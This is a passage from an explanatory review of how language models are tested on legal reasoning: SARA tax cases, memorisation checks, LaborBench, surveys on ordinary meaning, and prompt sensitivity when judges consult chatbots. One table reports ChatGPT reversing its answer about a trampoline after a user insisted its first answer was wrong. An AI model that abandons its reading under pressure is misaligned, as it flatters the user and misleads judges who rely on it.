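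With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 reached 100% accuracy on these small statutes. On statutes with three levels of definitions and three options at each level, its accuracy with the examples was only 81%, and many real tax provisions are more complicated than that. GPT-3 is long obsolete, so these scores don't show how well current models perform, but invented statutes are still an easy way to test whether a model is applying the text in the prompt or recalling a statute from its training data.

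### Writing a program instead of an answer

SARA's Prolog rules now have a second use. Instead of working out the tax itself, a language model can translate the case into Prolog and leave the deduction and arithmetic to the computer. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) compared the two approaches on the 100 tax cases, counting an answer as right only if it matched the correct tax to the nearest dollar.

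In one version of the translation, the model read the statutes and wrote all the necessary rules and facts itself. In the other, it received the hand-written rules and five similar cases that humans had already translated, and wrote only the facts of the new case. If a program failed to run properly or took longer than ten seconds, the system counted as having declined to answer.

Declining matters because a wrong tax return can cost far more than no return. Jurayj and colleagues priced each outcome as follows:

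- Declining costs $270, the US tax authority's estimate of what an average American spends on filing.
- Overstating the tax costs the full amount of the overstatement.
- Understating it by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true tax, whichever is larger, costs 20% of the shortfall, based on a real penalty.
- Anything else costs nothing.

If the true tax is $20,000, an answer of $30,000 costs $10,000 and an answer of $10,000 costs $2,000. An answer of $16,000 costs nothing, which is generous given that it is $4,000 too low. The average cost over all the cases is the lowest fee a company could charge for the service and still cover its users' losses, ignoring the cost of running the model.

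| System | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
| Answers $0 every time | 5 | 95 | 0 | $16,227 |
| GPT-4.1, direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1, with hand-written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| o3, direct answer | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| o3, writing its own rules | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |
| GPT-5, direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
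| GPT-5, writing its own rules | 53 | 13 | 34 | $123 |
| GPT-5, with hand-written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |

GPT-5's direct answers were right in 76 of 100 cases but still cost more than declining every case would have. With the hand-written rules, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 had almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4.1's average cost was nearly 16 times as high. A few very large mistakes can produce such a gap, and the uncertainty in GPT-4.1's average cost is larger than the average itself.

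Accepting an answer only when two runs agreed cut GPT-4.1's cost to $40. Doing so raised GPT-5's cost from $16 to $29, because GPT-5 declined to answer more often and made only three fewer errors. The $16 result is attributed to two agreeing runs in the paper's discussion, but to a single run in its results table.

The cheapest systems need someone to translate the law beforehand. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *On Verifiable Legal Reasoning*, had language models do this translation too, by extracting the statute's concepts and rules and testing the result on training cases. With this system, models that do not reason at length before answering averaged 76.4% on SARA's tax amounts, compared with 18.8% without it. Reasoning models reached 87.0% without it. These scores count any answer within 10% of the right amount as correct, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.

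### New numbers in old cases

SARA has been online since 2020, and its solutions are public. *Reasoners or Translators?* used the multiple-choice memorisation quiz discussed in connection with LegalBench and found large differences in how well models recognise SARA's original text. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100% is perfect recognition, Gemini 3 Pro scored at least 90.5% and GPT-4o at least 24.5%. Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest score for direct answers to SARA's yes-or-no cases, at 94.9%. This alone is weak evidence that memorisation raised its score, since a newer model may simply be better at law, and the paper acknowledges that the correlation does not establish a cause.

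Changing the numbers gives a better test. The researchers altered amounts and dates in the rules, amounts in the cases, or both, and recomputed the answers with Prolog. The table gives accuracy in percent on the yes-or-no cases that involve calculation:

| Model and method | Original | New case facts | New rules | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct | 80 | 80 | 81 | 80 |
| GPT-4o, through Prolog | 92 | 95 | 91 | 80 |
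| GPT-5, direct | 98 | 85 | 85 | 73 |
| GPT-5, through Prolog | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, direct | 99 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, through Prolog | 98 | 98 | 96 | 98 |

The falls in GPT-5's and Gemini 3 Pro's scores are consistent with memorisation. Rewording the cases without changing any numbers made little difference, so unfamiliar phrasing is probably not the cause. But some of the new items may also be harder. In the versions with new case facts, the false statements give a tax only 1% to 5% away from the right one, so a model that makes small arithmetic errors would misjudge them. This cannot fully explain the falls, because scores also fell in the version that changed only the rules and kept the original statements.

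*Reasoners or Translators?* concludes that contamination substantially inflates the scores of leading models, but its results on tax amounts suggest a smaller effect. After both the rules and the facts were changed, GPT-5's direct answers still matched the exact amount 74% of the time, down from 80% on the originals. A remembered dollar figure should usually be wrong after such changes, so memory can hardly explain most of that performance.

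The comparison with Prolog also favours Prolog because the researchers produced the new gold labels by running the hand-written Prolog rules, and the translating models were given those same rules. Wherever the rules depart slightly from the English text, a model that reads the English correctly loses a point that a model translating the facts keeps.

Translating cases into Prolog worked less well than answering directly on cases decided by concepts such as who is a dependent. GPT-5 scored 81% on those through Prolog and 90% when it answered directly. To use the hand-written rules, a model has to describe the story with a predefined vocabulary of 61 basic facts, and it can make mistakes in doing so even if it has understood the story.

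### Facts that contradict each other

Real clients also omit facts and contradict themselves. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) altered 91 SARA tax cases by either removing a necessary figure or adding a sentence that conflicted with a stated fact. They told six models to return a dollar amount, or nothing if the facts did not determine one.

GPT-5 mini came within 10% of the correct amount on 96.7% of the intact cases. When a figure was missing, it declined to answer about two thirds of the time and almost never gave the original answer. When the facts were contradictory, it declined only 1.2% of the time and gave the original answer in about three quarters of cases. In one case, Alice and Bob file both separately and jointly, and GPT-5 mini returned $6,621, the same amount as before the contradiction was added. When asked in a separate query whether the facts were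 consistent, the same model flagged 77% of the contradictions. Sadowski and Chudziak then discarded any answer for which the model had flagged the facts as contradictory, which lowered the six models' accuracy on intact cases by at most 5.1 points.

In the same check, the models reported that a necessary fact was missing 80% of the time on intact cases. They cited facts such as the taxpayer's age, blindness or itemised deductions, which a strict reader could require. SARA's gold answers rest on the assumption that whatever the story leaves out did not happen. A tax adviser would be right to ask Alice about these facts before answering, but that response would score zero on SARA.

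Contradictions about dependents were the hardest to catch. The four most accurate models flagged between 30% and 59% of them. But "Alice has a child" and "Alice has no dependents" can both be true, because a child is a dependent only if the child meets tests of age, residence and support. Sadowski and Chudziak therefore do not count every missed flag as an error. A model that does not flag such a pair may be applying the law more accurately than one that does.

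Scores on SARA also depend heavily on how researchers prompt and configure the model. GPT-5.2 came within 10% of the right amount on 29.7% of the intact cases in this study, while *Reasoners or Translators?* reports exact answers in 73% of cases for the same model on a medium reasoning setting. Sadowski and Chudziak left the model on its default setting and asked for only a single number, which gave it little room to work through the calculation.

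### LaborBench: statutes nobody edited

Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, built a test on state unemployment insurance laws as legislatures and agencies wrote them. Every US state runs unemployment insurance under its own statutes and regulations within a common federal framework. The answers come from the US Department of Labor, where about half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months comparing the states' laws for a 200-page set of tables. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 tables into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions and answers, and added yes-or-no questions based on the same tables.

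One LaborBench question is whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal unemployment tax law. SARA contains an edited version of the same federal definition, in section 3306, and gives the model that text along with a set of facts. In LaborBench, by contrast, a search program has to find the relevant provisions among the state's unemployment laws, and the model then has to compare statutes that different drafters worded differently.

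Hariri and Ho tested five models on LaborBench's yes-or-no questions. Accuracy averaged 54% when the models answered from memory and 66% when they received the five sections a search program ranked highest. The best combination of search program and model reached 72%. These were mostly small models from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. DeepSeek-V3 scored 83% on SARA's yes-or-no cases and at most 67% on LaborBench. Part of that gap comes from the search, which SARA doesn't require because its text is already in the prompt.

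Search is only part of the problem. Hariri and Ho checked 30 outputs by hand and found that the right provision was among the five sections 93% of the time. Even when the model also cited that provision, its answer differed from the gold label about a fifth of the time, though in a sample this small that is only a handful of answers.

Some of those disagreements could come from errors in the labels. Hariri and Ho score models against the Department's tables as they stand, so any mistake in the tables counts against a model that reads the statute correctly. Checking the tables is slow because the Department has not released the citations behind its entries. The review of 30 outputs tested whether the models had found the right provisions, so it does not measure how often the lawyers' answers were wrong.

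A label can be wrong in at least two ways even if nobody misreads a statute. The lawyers also consider court decisions, which the models were not given. Some of the tables list only the states that depart from the federal rule, so the benchmark records "no" for every other state, including any that the lawyers overlooked.

Under both Colorado and federal law, a business can become an employer by having someone at work on 20 days of the year, each in a different week. In the paper's example of a model error, Google's Gemini gave the Colorado threshold as 20 days and the federal one as 20 weeks, and so reported a difference that does not exist. The mistake may have come from the Department's table, which shortens the federal test to the "20 Weeks/$1,500 Rule".

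### What the editing takes out

When a model gets Alice's case wrong, anyone can find the faulty step, because the rule is short, the facts are complete by convention and a program confirms the answer. A wrong answer on LaborBench could come from an error in the search, the model or the table, or from a real disagreement about what a state's law means, and a lawyer may need an afternoon to find out which.

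SARA makes its rules unambiguous by settling questions of meaning before the model sees the case. Section 7703, for instance, depends on whether a household was a child's principal home for more than half the year. If a boy spends alternate weeks with each parent and the summer with his grandmother, somebody has to decide what "principal" means before applying the rule. A SARA case would state where the boy lived, so its writer would already have made that decision, much like the programmer who added the rule that any bicycle is a vehicle.

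SARA also makes the definition of income unambiguous by treating a person's gross income as the sum of all the income and payments she receives. Real taxpayers and the authorities argue over whether a particular payment was income, but this assumption rules out that dispute.

A low score on SARA therefore counts against using a model for legal work, because a model that loses track of four short paragraphs will not manage harder texts. A high score is good evidence of statutory reasoning, at least when the numbers are new, but it is little evidence of how the model would choose between two meanings. Blair-Stanek and colleagues mention *Nix v. Hedden*, in which the US Supreme Court decided whether tomatoes were "vegetables" under a customs statute. A SARA-style version would state as a fact that the tomato is a vegetable and have the model calculate the duty the importer owed.

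## The vehicle survey: comparing models with ordinary readers

When a court applies a text's ordinary meaning, it may need to decide whether a tomato is a vegetable or a bicycle is a vehicle. A survey of ordinary people comes close to measuring what the court wants to know. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts, who said at the oral argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* that probably the most useful way to settle such questions would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English on what the text means.

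If the legal test is how ordinary speakers understand a word, the minority's answers are part of what the court is asking about, whereas on a SARA case they would be mistakes. The better ground truth is therefore the percentage of people who give each answer, and a model does well if it is calibrated to those percentages.

### Seventy-three people and 25 objects

Researchers now compare models with ordinary readers using a survey from *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (Tobia, 2020). The survey tested whether dictionaries and data on word usage lead judges to the meaning that people actually give a word. Some participants saw only a dictionary definition or usage data, attached to a made-up word. The participants relevant here saw the word "vehicle" itself, without a definition or usage data, and answered yes or no to questions such as "Is a car a vehicle?" for 25 objects. The questions did not mention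 a park or a rule.

Tobia recruited lay participants on a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of these, 97% counted a truck as a vehicle and 5% counted a pair of crutches. They were more divided on a bicycle (67%), an electric wheelchair (51%) and a wooden canoe (45%). Judges and law students who took the survey gave similar answers and were also split on the canoe. Tobia concludes that in such cases there may be no clear fact about ordinary meaning.

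In the survey, 66% of respondents said that a nonfunctioning truck decorated as a war memorial was a vehicle. Schauer thought Fuller's memorial truck was plainly a vehicle. About a third of these respondents would have disagreed, although Fuller's truck still ran and the survey's did not.

Far fewer people judged these objects than the 2,835 that later studies report for the survey. Tobia asked lay participants about "vehicle" in two experiments with 25 objects. One divided 201 people among three methods, and the other divided 2,835 among four methods and ten words. In either case, only about 70 people judged the objects from their own understanding of "vehicle". The published percentages fit this, because each one corresponds to a whole number of people out of 73. With 73 respondents, the margin of error for percentages near 50% is about 11 points either way, compared with about two points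 for 2,835 respondents.

With only 73 respondents, one answer can decide whether an object counts as a vehicle, which matters when a court needs a yes or a no. Tobia does not say what share of people must agree before an object falls within a word's ordinary meaning, but tries cutoffs of 50%, 75% and 90%. At 75%, a horse-drawn carriage is a vehicle and an airplane isn't, because 55 people said yes to the carriage and 54 to the airplane. At 50%, the wheelchair is a vehicle by one vote. Five of the 73 said that a vehicle is not a vehicle, so a few answers are probably careless.

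### Asking ChatGPT a hundred times

Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, used the survey as a benchmark for the model behind ChatGPT. They chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over the stronger GPT-4 because they wanted a spread of replies and worried that GPT-4's greater accuracy would come with less variety. If a model gives a 51% probability to the reading that includes bicycles and 49% to the one that excludes them, a court that sees only the model's best answer won't learn that the two readings were almost equally probable.

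To get varied replies, they set the model's temperature to 1. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. At that setting, a reply with a 70% probability under the model should appear in about 70 of 100 attempts. They asked about each object 100 times and used the share of "yes" replies as an estimate of the share of people who would say yes. The whole project, which included 17 such tasks, took 42,500 requests and cost about $50.

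The model's uncertainty about whether a canoe is a vehicle could come from something other than disagreement among people. The method of using a hundred replies from one model in place of a hundred readers therefore needs to be checked against a survey.

Engel and McAdams began with the survey's own question, whether the object is a vehicle. The table shows some of the results.

| Object | People who said yes | GPT-3.5 Turbo replies of "yes" |
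|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 100% |
| Golf cart | 88% | 100% |
| Airplane | 74% | 100% |
| Bicycle | 67% | 100% |
| Memorial truck | 66% | 100% |
| Electric wheelchair | 51% | over 85% |
| Toy car | 30% | over 85% |
| Drone | 19% | over 85% |
| Zip line | 10% | 0% |
| Crutches | 5% | 0% |

The model agrees with the majority about the bicycle, but none of its replies reflect the view of the third of people who disagreed. It disagrees with the majority about the toy car and the drone.

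They tried three more prompts. Asking the model to define "vehicle" before classifying the object did not substantially improve the results. Next they told it that 2,835 people had answered the question and asked it to estimate what percentage had said yes, but its estimates were also far from the survey results. Finally, they kept that question but replaced the percentage with a seven-step scale, from "(almost) none" through "about half of them" to "(almost) all". These answers came much closer to the survey results, and they used this prompt for the rest of their work.

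With the winning prompt, the model predicts how other people classified a canoe instead of classifying it itself, as it did with the original prompt. That may be the better question for a court interested in ordinary speakers. But each reply is now an estimate of the split among people, which removes much of the reason for choosing a weaker model with more varied replies.

### What a p-value of 0.915 means

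Engel and McAdams compared the model with the survey using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures how far apart two lists of numbers are. Here each list contains 25 percentages, one per object. For any value x, let F(x) be the share of a list's percentages that are at or below x. The test looks for the value of x at which the two lists differ most:

D = the largest value of |F_people(x) − F_model(x)|

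On the direct question, GPT-3.5 Turbo's percentage was 100% for 11 of the 25 objects, while the highest human percentage was 97%. All 25 human percentages are therefore at or below 99%, but only 14 of the model's are. The gap at x = 99% is 25/25 − 14/25, or 0.44.

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both lists came from the same distribution. Researchers usually call a difference significant when it is below 0.05. The p-value for the direct question was 0.0054, so Engel and McAdams concluded that the model's replies differed from people's.

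Kruse (2026), in *The Ordinary Meaning Bot*, reports a much better match. He had GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, simulate the 2,835 participants by answering as people with realistic demographic profiles. The comparison with the human data gave a p-value of 0.915, meaning that if there were no underlying difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 92% of the time.

Judging by the number, he probably compared 25 human percentages with 25 simulated ones, as Engel and McAdams did, rather than thousands of individual answers. For two lists of 25 numbers, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.915 when the largest gap is 4/25, or 0.16.

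If so, the result is weaker than it sounds. With lists this short, the p-value would fall below 0.05 only if the gap reached 0.40, so a model could differ considerably from people without the test detecting it. Simulating more participants doesn't help, because the human percentages still come from about 73 people.

The test also ignores which percentage belongs to which object. Consider an invented model that has been badly scrambled:

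| Object | People | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | 97% | 5% |
| Canoe | 45% | 97% |
| Crutches | 5% | 45% |

Both lists contain the numbers 5, 45 and 97, so D is 0 and the p-value is 1, the best possible result. Yet this model predicts that people are more likely to call a pair of crutches a vehicle than to call a truck one. GPT-4o very probably made no such mistakes, but a p-value of 0.915 cannot rule them out.

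A more useful check is to subtract the two percentages for each object and average the differences, ignoring their signs. Tobia did this for the traditional tools and found that lay participants who had only a dictionary definition differed from those using their own sense of "vehicle" by an average of 21.7 points, and those who had only usage data differed by 24.1. A judge could use the same figure for GPT-4o to see whether the simulation is any better than a dictionary.

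### Whether a survey can settle what a law means

Even if a model matched the survey results perfectly, the match would be only as useful as the survey. Lee and Mouritsen, who favor studying word use in large collections of text, argue in *The Corpus and the Critics* (2021) that surveys give no special access to people's knowledge of their language. They also object that the vehicle survey ignores context.

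The objection about context is strong. In the survey, 93% of people called an ambulance a vehicle, but that does not help a court decide whether the park's rule should keep one out. The wording of a rule can also change which objects a word covers. Tobia suggests that a ban on "any and all vehicles" could reasonably include bicycles, while a ban on "only cars, trucks, and other vehicles" points to a narrower reading.

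Engel and McAdams reply that evidence from the wrong context is still better than none and can create a weak presumption. They also point out that a prompt can supply the context, and they told the model about the park rule, several other rules and various purposes. However, the survey did not ask people about any of these, so there are no human answers to compare with the model's. The survey therefore becomes less useful for checking the model's answers as prompts come closer to real legal questions.

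Another objection is that ordinary meaning is not purely factual. Grove (2022), in *Testing Textualism's "Ordinary Meaning"*, questions the use of surveys to test whether judges reached the "right answer". A court has to decide, for instance, how well informed its imagined reader should be, and it cannot settle that with a survey. Engel and McAdams accept this but argue that once a court has chosen its reader, how that reader would understand the text is still a question of fact. That seems right, but the choice of reader also determines whom to survey.

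McGinnis and Rappaport (2024), in *What Is Original Public Meaning?*, describe a dispute among scholars who interpret laws by their public meaning when enacted. Some take this to be the meaning that the general public would have understood, and others the meaning that people with more legal knowledge would have understood. The choice may not matter much for "vehicle", since judges, law students and lay people gave similar answers. It would matter for a word such as "trespass", which has a specialized legal meaning.

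Ordinary people may not want the everyday sense of a word to prevail in law. In *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People*, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse (2023) found across five studies that lay people regularly take phrases in law to have technical legal meanings. A person asked about a noun on its own could well answer differently after learning that it came from a statute.

Engel and McAdams defend their benchmark by noting that researchers using other methods have put the objects in roughly the same order. That agreement supports ranking a truck above a canoe, but not the exact percentages. The survey is good evidence of how people use the word "vehicle" on its own, but only partial evidence of what "No vehicles in the park" means.

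### Tuned prompts, leaked answers and other words

Engel and McAdams tried four prompts and kept the one whose results best fit the survey, so its fit is partly a result of that selection. *Corpus Linguistics v. LLM AIs*, a Volokh Conspiracy post by advocates of corpus tools, makes this criticism and adds that the chosen prompt still matched the survey responses poorly on the wheelchair, the skateboard and the toy car.

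They present the work as a proof of concept and point out that computer scientists routinely test programs against benchmarks. But computer scientists also normally keep the data they use to tune a program separate from the data they use to test it. A researcher could choose the prompt on 12 of the objects and test it on the other 13. An even better test could use the survey answers Tobia has already collected for nine other words, including "weapon", "labor" and "food", with 25 items for each.

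Kruse proposes a tool with a locked prompt, which would stop a litigant from trying different wordings until one produced a helpful answer. But locking the prompt doesn't remove the circularity if someone fitted the prompt to the survey beforehand.

The models may also have seen the survey in their training data. Tobia's article came out in 2020, before GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it shows most of the percentages only as bars in a chart, and Engel and McAdams had to get the numbers from him. GPT-3.5 Turbo's poor replies to the direct question also suggest that it wasn't reproducing the results. The risk is greater for models trained since 2024, because Engel and McAdams printed the percentage for every object. Kruse also discusses contamination. The clearest check would be a new survey on objects such as hoverboards, cargo bikes and submarines, which would serve the same purpose as changing the numbers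 in SARA.

"Vehicle" is an odd word to rely on, because few words in a contract or a statute have attracted as much legal commentary. In January 2024, Engel and McAdams found 2,602 law articles that use "vehicle" and "park" in the same sentence. A model trained on such articles could have learned what legal scholars say about the word as well as how other people use it.

Results on other words are less encouraging. Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short insurance disputes, each containing a policy definition and a description of a loss. In one, a navigation device is damaged in a minor car accident, and the question is whether it counts as a car "accessory". An earlier study had collected answers from 1,338 native English speakers in the United States, who could say that the loss was covered, that it wasn't, or that they couldn't decide. The answers of the 15 models tested were at best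 moderately correlated with people's. The models were GPT-4 and 14 open models, so current systems may do better. But correlation compares answers item by item, unlike the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and these items put the disputed word in a clause and a set of facts, as a real case would.

Tobia is among the critics. He wrote *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (2025) with linguists and computer scientists, and the paper advises judges not to rely on a chatbot's direct answers about what a legal text means.

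Surveys can also cover more than single words. In an earlier survey, Tobia, Slocum and Nourse asked 4,500 people about situations that trigger the canons, the rules of thumb judges use to interpret statutes. Comparing a model's answers with theirs would test whether it interprets a whole provision as people do, which can't be tested with a list of 25 objects.

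## Reworded questions: whether a model's reading stays the same

In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and then whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it "can be considered a part of landscaping". The question arose in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. A contractor had put a trampoline in a family's backyard, and the family later sued him over their daughter's injuries. His insurance covered claims arising from his landscaping work. Newsom described the experiment in a concurring opinion, which gives one judge's views rather than the court's reasons.

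Judge Kevin Newsom argued that models learn from so much text, from dissertations to gossip rags, that they can usefully predict how ordinary people use words. He also thought that judges who disclosed their research would find it harder to shop around for a helpful chatbot than for a helpful dictionary. That is true only if the model has low prompt sensitivity, meaning that its answer changes little when a judge rewords the question without changing the legal issue.

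Newsom tried again later that year in *United States v. Deleon*, where a longer prison sentence depended on whether a victim threatened with a gun had been "physically restrained". This time he asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning ten times each, starting a new chat every time. The answers tended to emphasize physical force or physical barriers, although his court had held that the rule could apply without physical contact. Repeating an identical prompt shows whether the answer varies by chance, but not whether it would change if the question were reworded.

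### The trampoline question, reworded

Waldon and colleagues, including Tobia, tried to reverse the answers in both cases using questions that a careful judge might ask. They used Ministral 8B, a small open model that anyone can run, at a temperature of 0.1, which keeps random variation low. They also fixed the random seed so that others could reproduce the answers. With Newsom's own wording, Ministral's answers broadly matched those he had received.

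The table shows how the answers about the trampoline changed. The last row comes from an experiment by Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert, which Waldon and colleagues describe.

| Model | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Is installing an in-ground trampoline "landscaping"? | Yes, it can be part of landscaping |
| Ministral 8B | The same | It can be a form of landscaping, but "hardscaping" is more accurate |
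| Ministral 8B | The same, plus "If not, what would you call it?" | It is not typically landscaping in the traditional sense |
| ChatGPT | The original question again, after the user had told it that its "yes" was wrong | Landscaping typically does not include it |

No judge would publish an exchange like the one in the last row, because the user is obviously pushing for a different answer. The third row is more worrying because a judge could easily add that question without meaning to influence the answer. Waldon and colleagues call the added question neutral, but that is debatable, since asking for another name hints that "landscaping" may be the wrong one.

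Their result for "physically restrained" is weaker. They asked Ministral what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase, and it listed six, including feeling held back emotionally or psychologically. They think this contradicts its earlier definition, which was about physical force or means. But asking for several meanings naturally brings in more remote ones. Neither answer mentions a person held at gunpoint.

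Ministral's answer to each prompt was also sampled only once, so the experiment can't measure how often the extra wording would change the result. Waldon and colleagues present it as a proof of concept and acknowledge that larger models may be harder to steer.

### From 20 paraphrases to 2,000

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to interpret contracts. They argued that models could find a term's ordinary meaning in context, measure its ambiguity and fill gaps in an agreement. They used five contract scenarios, with 20 machine-generated paraphrases of each, and discussed the danger of "leading prompts" that push a model toward an answer. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), by James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein, re-examines their methods and finds that the results depend heavily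 on minor choices in applying them.

In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi increased the number of paraphrases to 2,000 for each of the same five scenarios. Claude 3.5 wrote them, rewording the facts, the question and the disputed term. Choi measured how much probability each model assigned to each of the two possible answers. Purushothama and colleagues report that he found considerable prompt sensitivity across various models, training methods and ways of converting a model's output into an answer.

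A paraphrase can change the probability a model assigns to an answer without changing which answer is more likely. If it lowers the probability of "covered" from 95% to 60%, the result still favors the policyholder, while a drop from 55% to 45% reverses it. The second change matters more to a judge who wants only a yes or a no, but the first matters more if the judge wants to know how ambiguous the contract is, one of the uses Arbel and Hoffman proposed, because it makes a clear case look doubtful.

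Choi used 10,000 paraphrases, enough to describe the spread of answers in detail, but covered only five disputes. The paraphrases were machine-written, and some changed the wording substantially, so a different answer may occasionally have been justified.

### Nine wordings for 138 insurance claims

Purushothama and colleagues used far more disputes and far fewer wordings, all of which they wrote themselves. They took the 138 short insurance disputes mentioned in connection with the vehicle survey, which an earlier team had based on 46 real-world policy scenarios. Each prompt tells the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed term, and only the final question changes. For a contractor called John who has installed a trampoline, the nine versions, slightly shortened, are:

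| Question | What "yes" or "A" means |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Covered |
| Is John not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | Not covered |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Covered |
| Is John covered? A. Covered. B. Not covered. | Covered |
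| Is John covered? A. Not covered. B. Covered. | Not covered |

They tested 15 models: eight versions of Meta's Llama 3, two each of OLMo 2 and Gemma, one Ministral, and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. The Llama models range from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Some of the 15 are base models, trained only to continue text, and others are instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests.

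Apart from GPT-4, none of these models had much training beyond those stages. The researchers preferred such models because Newsom's argument relies on the amount of text that models are trained on, and a base model has already been trained on nearly all of it. Their results therefore test his argument well, but they are a poor guide to the chatbots people use now.

The researchers mostly took a model's answers from its next-word probabilities rather than from the text it wrote. The prompt usually ended with a cue such as "Final answer is:". They added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" as the next word, did the same for "no", and chose the answer with the larger total. They compared the two methods by hand and found this one more reliable, partly because a written reply does not always choose one of the options.

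### Changed answers and stuck ones

On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 claims. The tuned version of Llama 8B rejected every claim, and both versions of Llama 1B accepted every claim. The paper compares such models to stopped clocks, which are sometimes right but don't track the time.

Models gave the same answer under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and claim. This is a strict test, because a single different answer is enough to fail it. GPT-4 passed on only five of the 138 claims, but it gave the same answer under at least seven of the nine wordings on 125 of them.

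A fairer measure is the share of a model's answers that differ from its own most common answer to the same claim. From the paper's counts, this share was 18% for GPT-4 and 33% for the other 14 models. Answering by coin toss would give about 36%, so most of these models were barely more consistent than chance.

They weren't necessarily answering at random, though. The tuned version of Llama 1B split five to four on 129 claims. A model that always says "yes" and always picks option A would produce the same split, because those responses mean "covered" in five rows of the table above and "not covered" in the other four. If that is what happened, the model was repeating the same responses regardless of the wording, rather than changing its reading of the policy.

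Some of the wordings are also unreasonable. Few judges would ask, "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", and Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that people find this version hard too. "Is John not covered?" is ambiguous, because an English speaker who answers "no" could mean that John is covered or that he isn't.

Even without the four wordings that most often drew a model's less common answer, the answers were unanimous in only 33% of cases. Those four were the two with "disagree", "Do you agree that John is not covered?" and the first of the two A-or-B versions. Changing "Do you agree that John is covered?" to "Do you agree that John is not covered?" moved the share of claims that Llama 70B accepted by 44 percentage points in the base version and 46 in the tuned one.

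### Consistency is not agreement with people

A model can keep its answer under every wording and still read a policy differently from most people. To compare the models with people, Purushothama and colleagues used an average of about 30 human answers per claim, collected by the earlier team. They subtracted each model's probability of "not covered" from its probability of "covered":

Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered)

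They then used R² to measure how well a straight-line fit on Δ predicted the share of people who said the claim was covered. R² is the proportion of the variation in people's answers that the line accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means that Δ does not help predict the answers. The table gives each model's highest R² across the nine wordings, its answers to the plain question, and how often it departed from its own most common answer.

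| Model | Claims accepted, of 138 | Departures from its own most common answer | Best R² with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B, tuned | 0 | 23% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B, tuned | 131 | 25% | 0.06 |
| Llama 70B, tuned | 59 | 29% | 0.52 |
| Ministral 8B, tuned | 75 | 30% | 0.27 |
| Llama 1B, tuned | 138 | 44% | 0.01 |

Consistency alone was a poor basis for choosing among the open models in the study. A majority of people would have accepted 84 of the claims. The tuned Llama 8B, the most consistent model after GPT-4, accepted none of them when asked the plain question. Gemma, the next most consistent, accepted nearly everything. Llama 70B changed its answers more often than either, but its answers matched people's much better.

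GPT-4's R² of 0.60 is better than it may look. With 30 people per claim, human percentages near 50% have a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so even a model that predicted the public's views exactly would score below 1.

GPT-4 was overconfident, however. On the fitted line, about 80% of people thought a claim was covered when GPT-4 put nearly all its probability on "covered", and about 30% still thought so when it put nearly all its probability on "not covered". With the probability cutoff chosen to best fit the human answers, GPT-4 matched the majority on 83% of claims, compared with 61% for always answering "covered".

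A model's probabilities can also contain information that its answers leave out. When the researchers asked the tuned Llama 70B whether it agreed that a claim was not covered, its probabilities were still weakly related to people's views (R² = 0.26). But it answered "not covered" almost every time, so a judge reading only its answers would have learned almost nothing about how the claims differed.

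One of GPT-4's largest disagreements with people involves Belinda, a sculptor who fills her bathtub with paint. The tub cracks, the paint ruins her walls, and her insurance policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, with a Δ of 0.85, while only 17% of people did. People may have said no because paint isn't water. The researchers added an instruction, only for the models, to consider how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub inside the house fits that phrase well. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from asking GPT-4 a narrower question than the people answered.

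*Generative Misinterpretation* distinguishes a reliability gap, where results are not consistent or reproducible, from an epistemic gap, where the method may not measure ordinary meaning. Better consistency closes only the reliability gap. On 25 questions about what is reasonable, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) finds that models' answers generally resembled people's but were less varied and leaned more toward governments and corporations. On a question about detaining immigrants, a randomly chosen model answer was higher on the scale than a randomly chosen human one about 94% of the time, where 50% would mean that neither group tended to answer higher. Most of the other differences were much smaller.

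### Newer models

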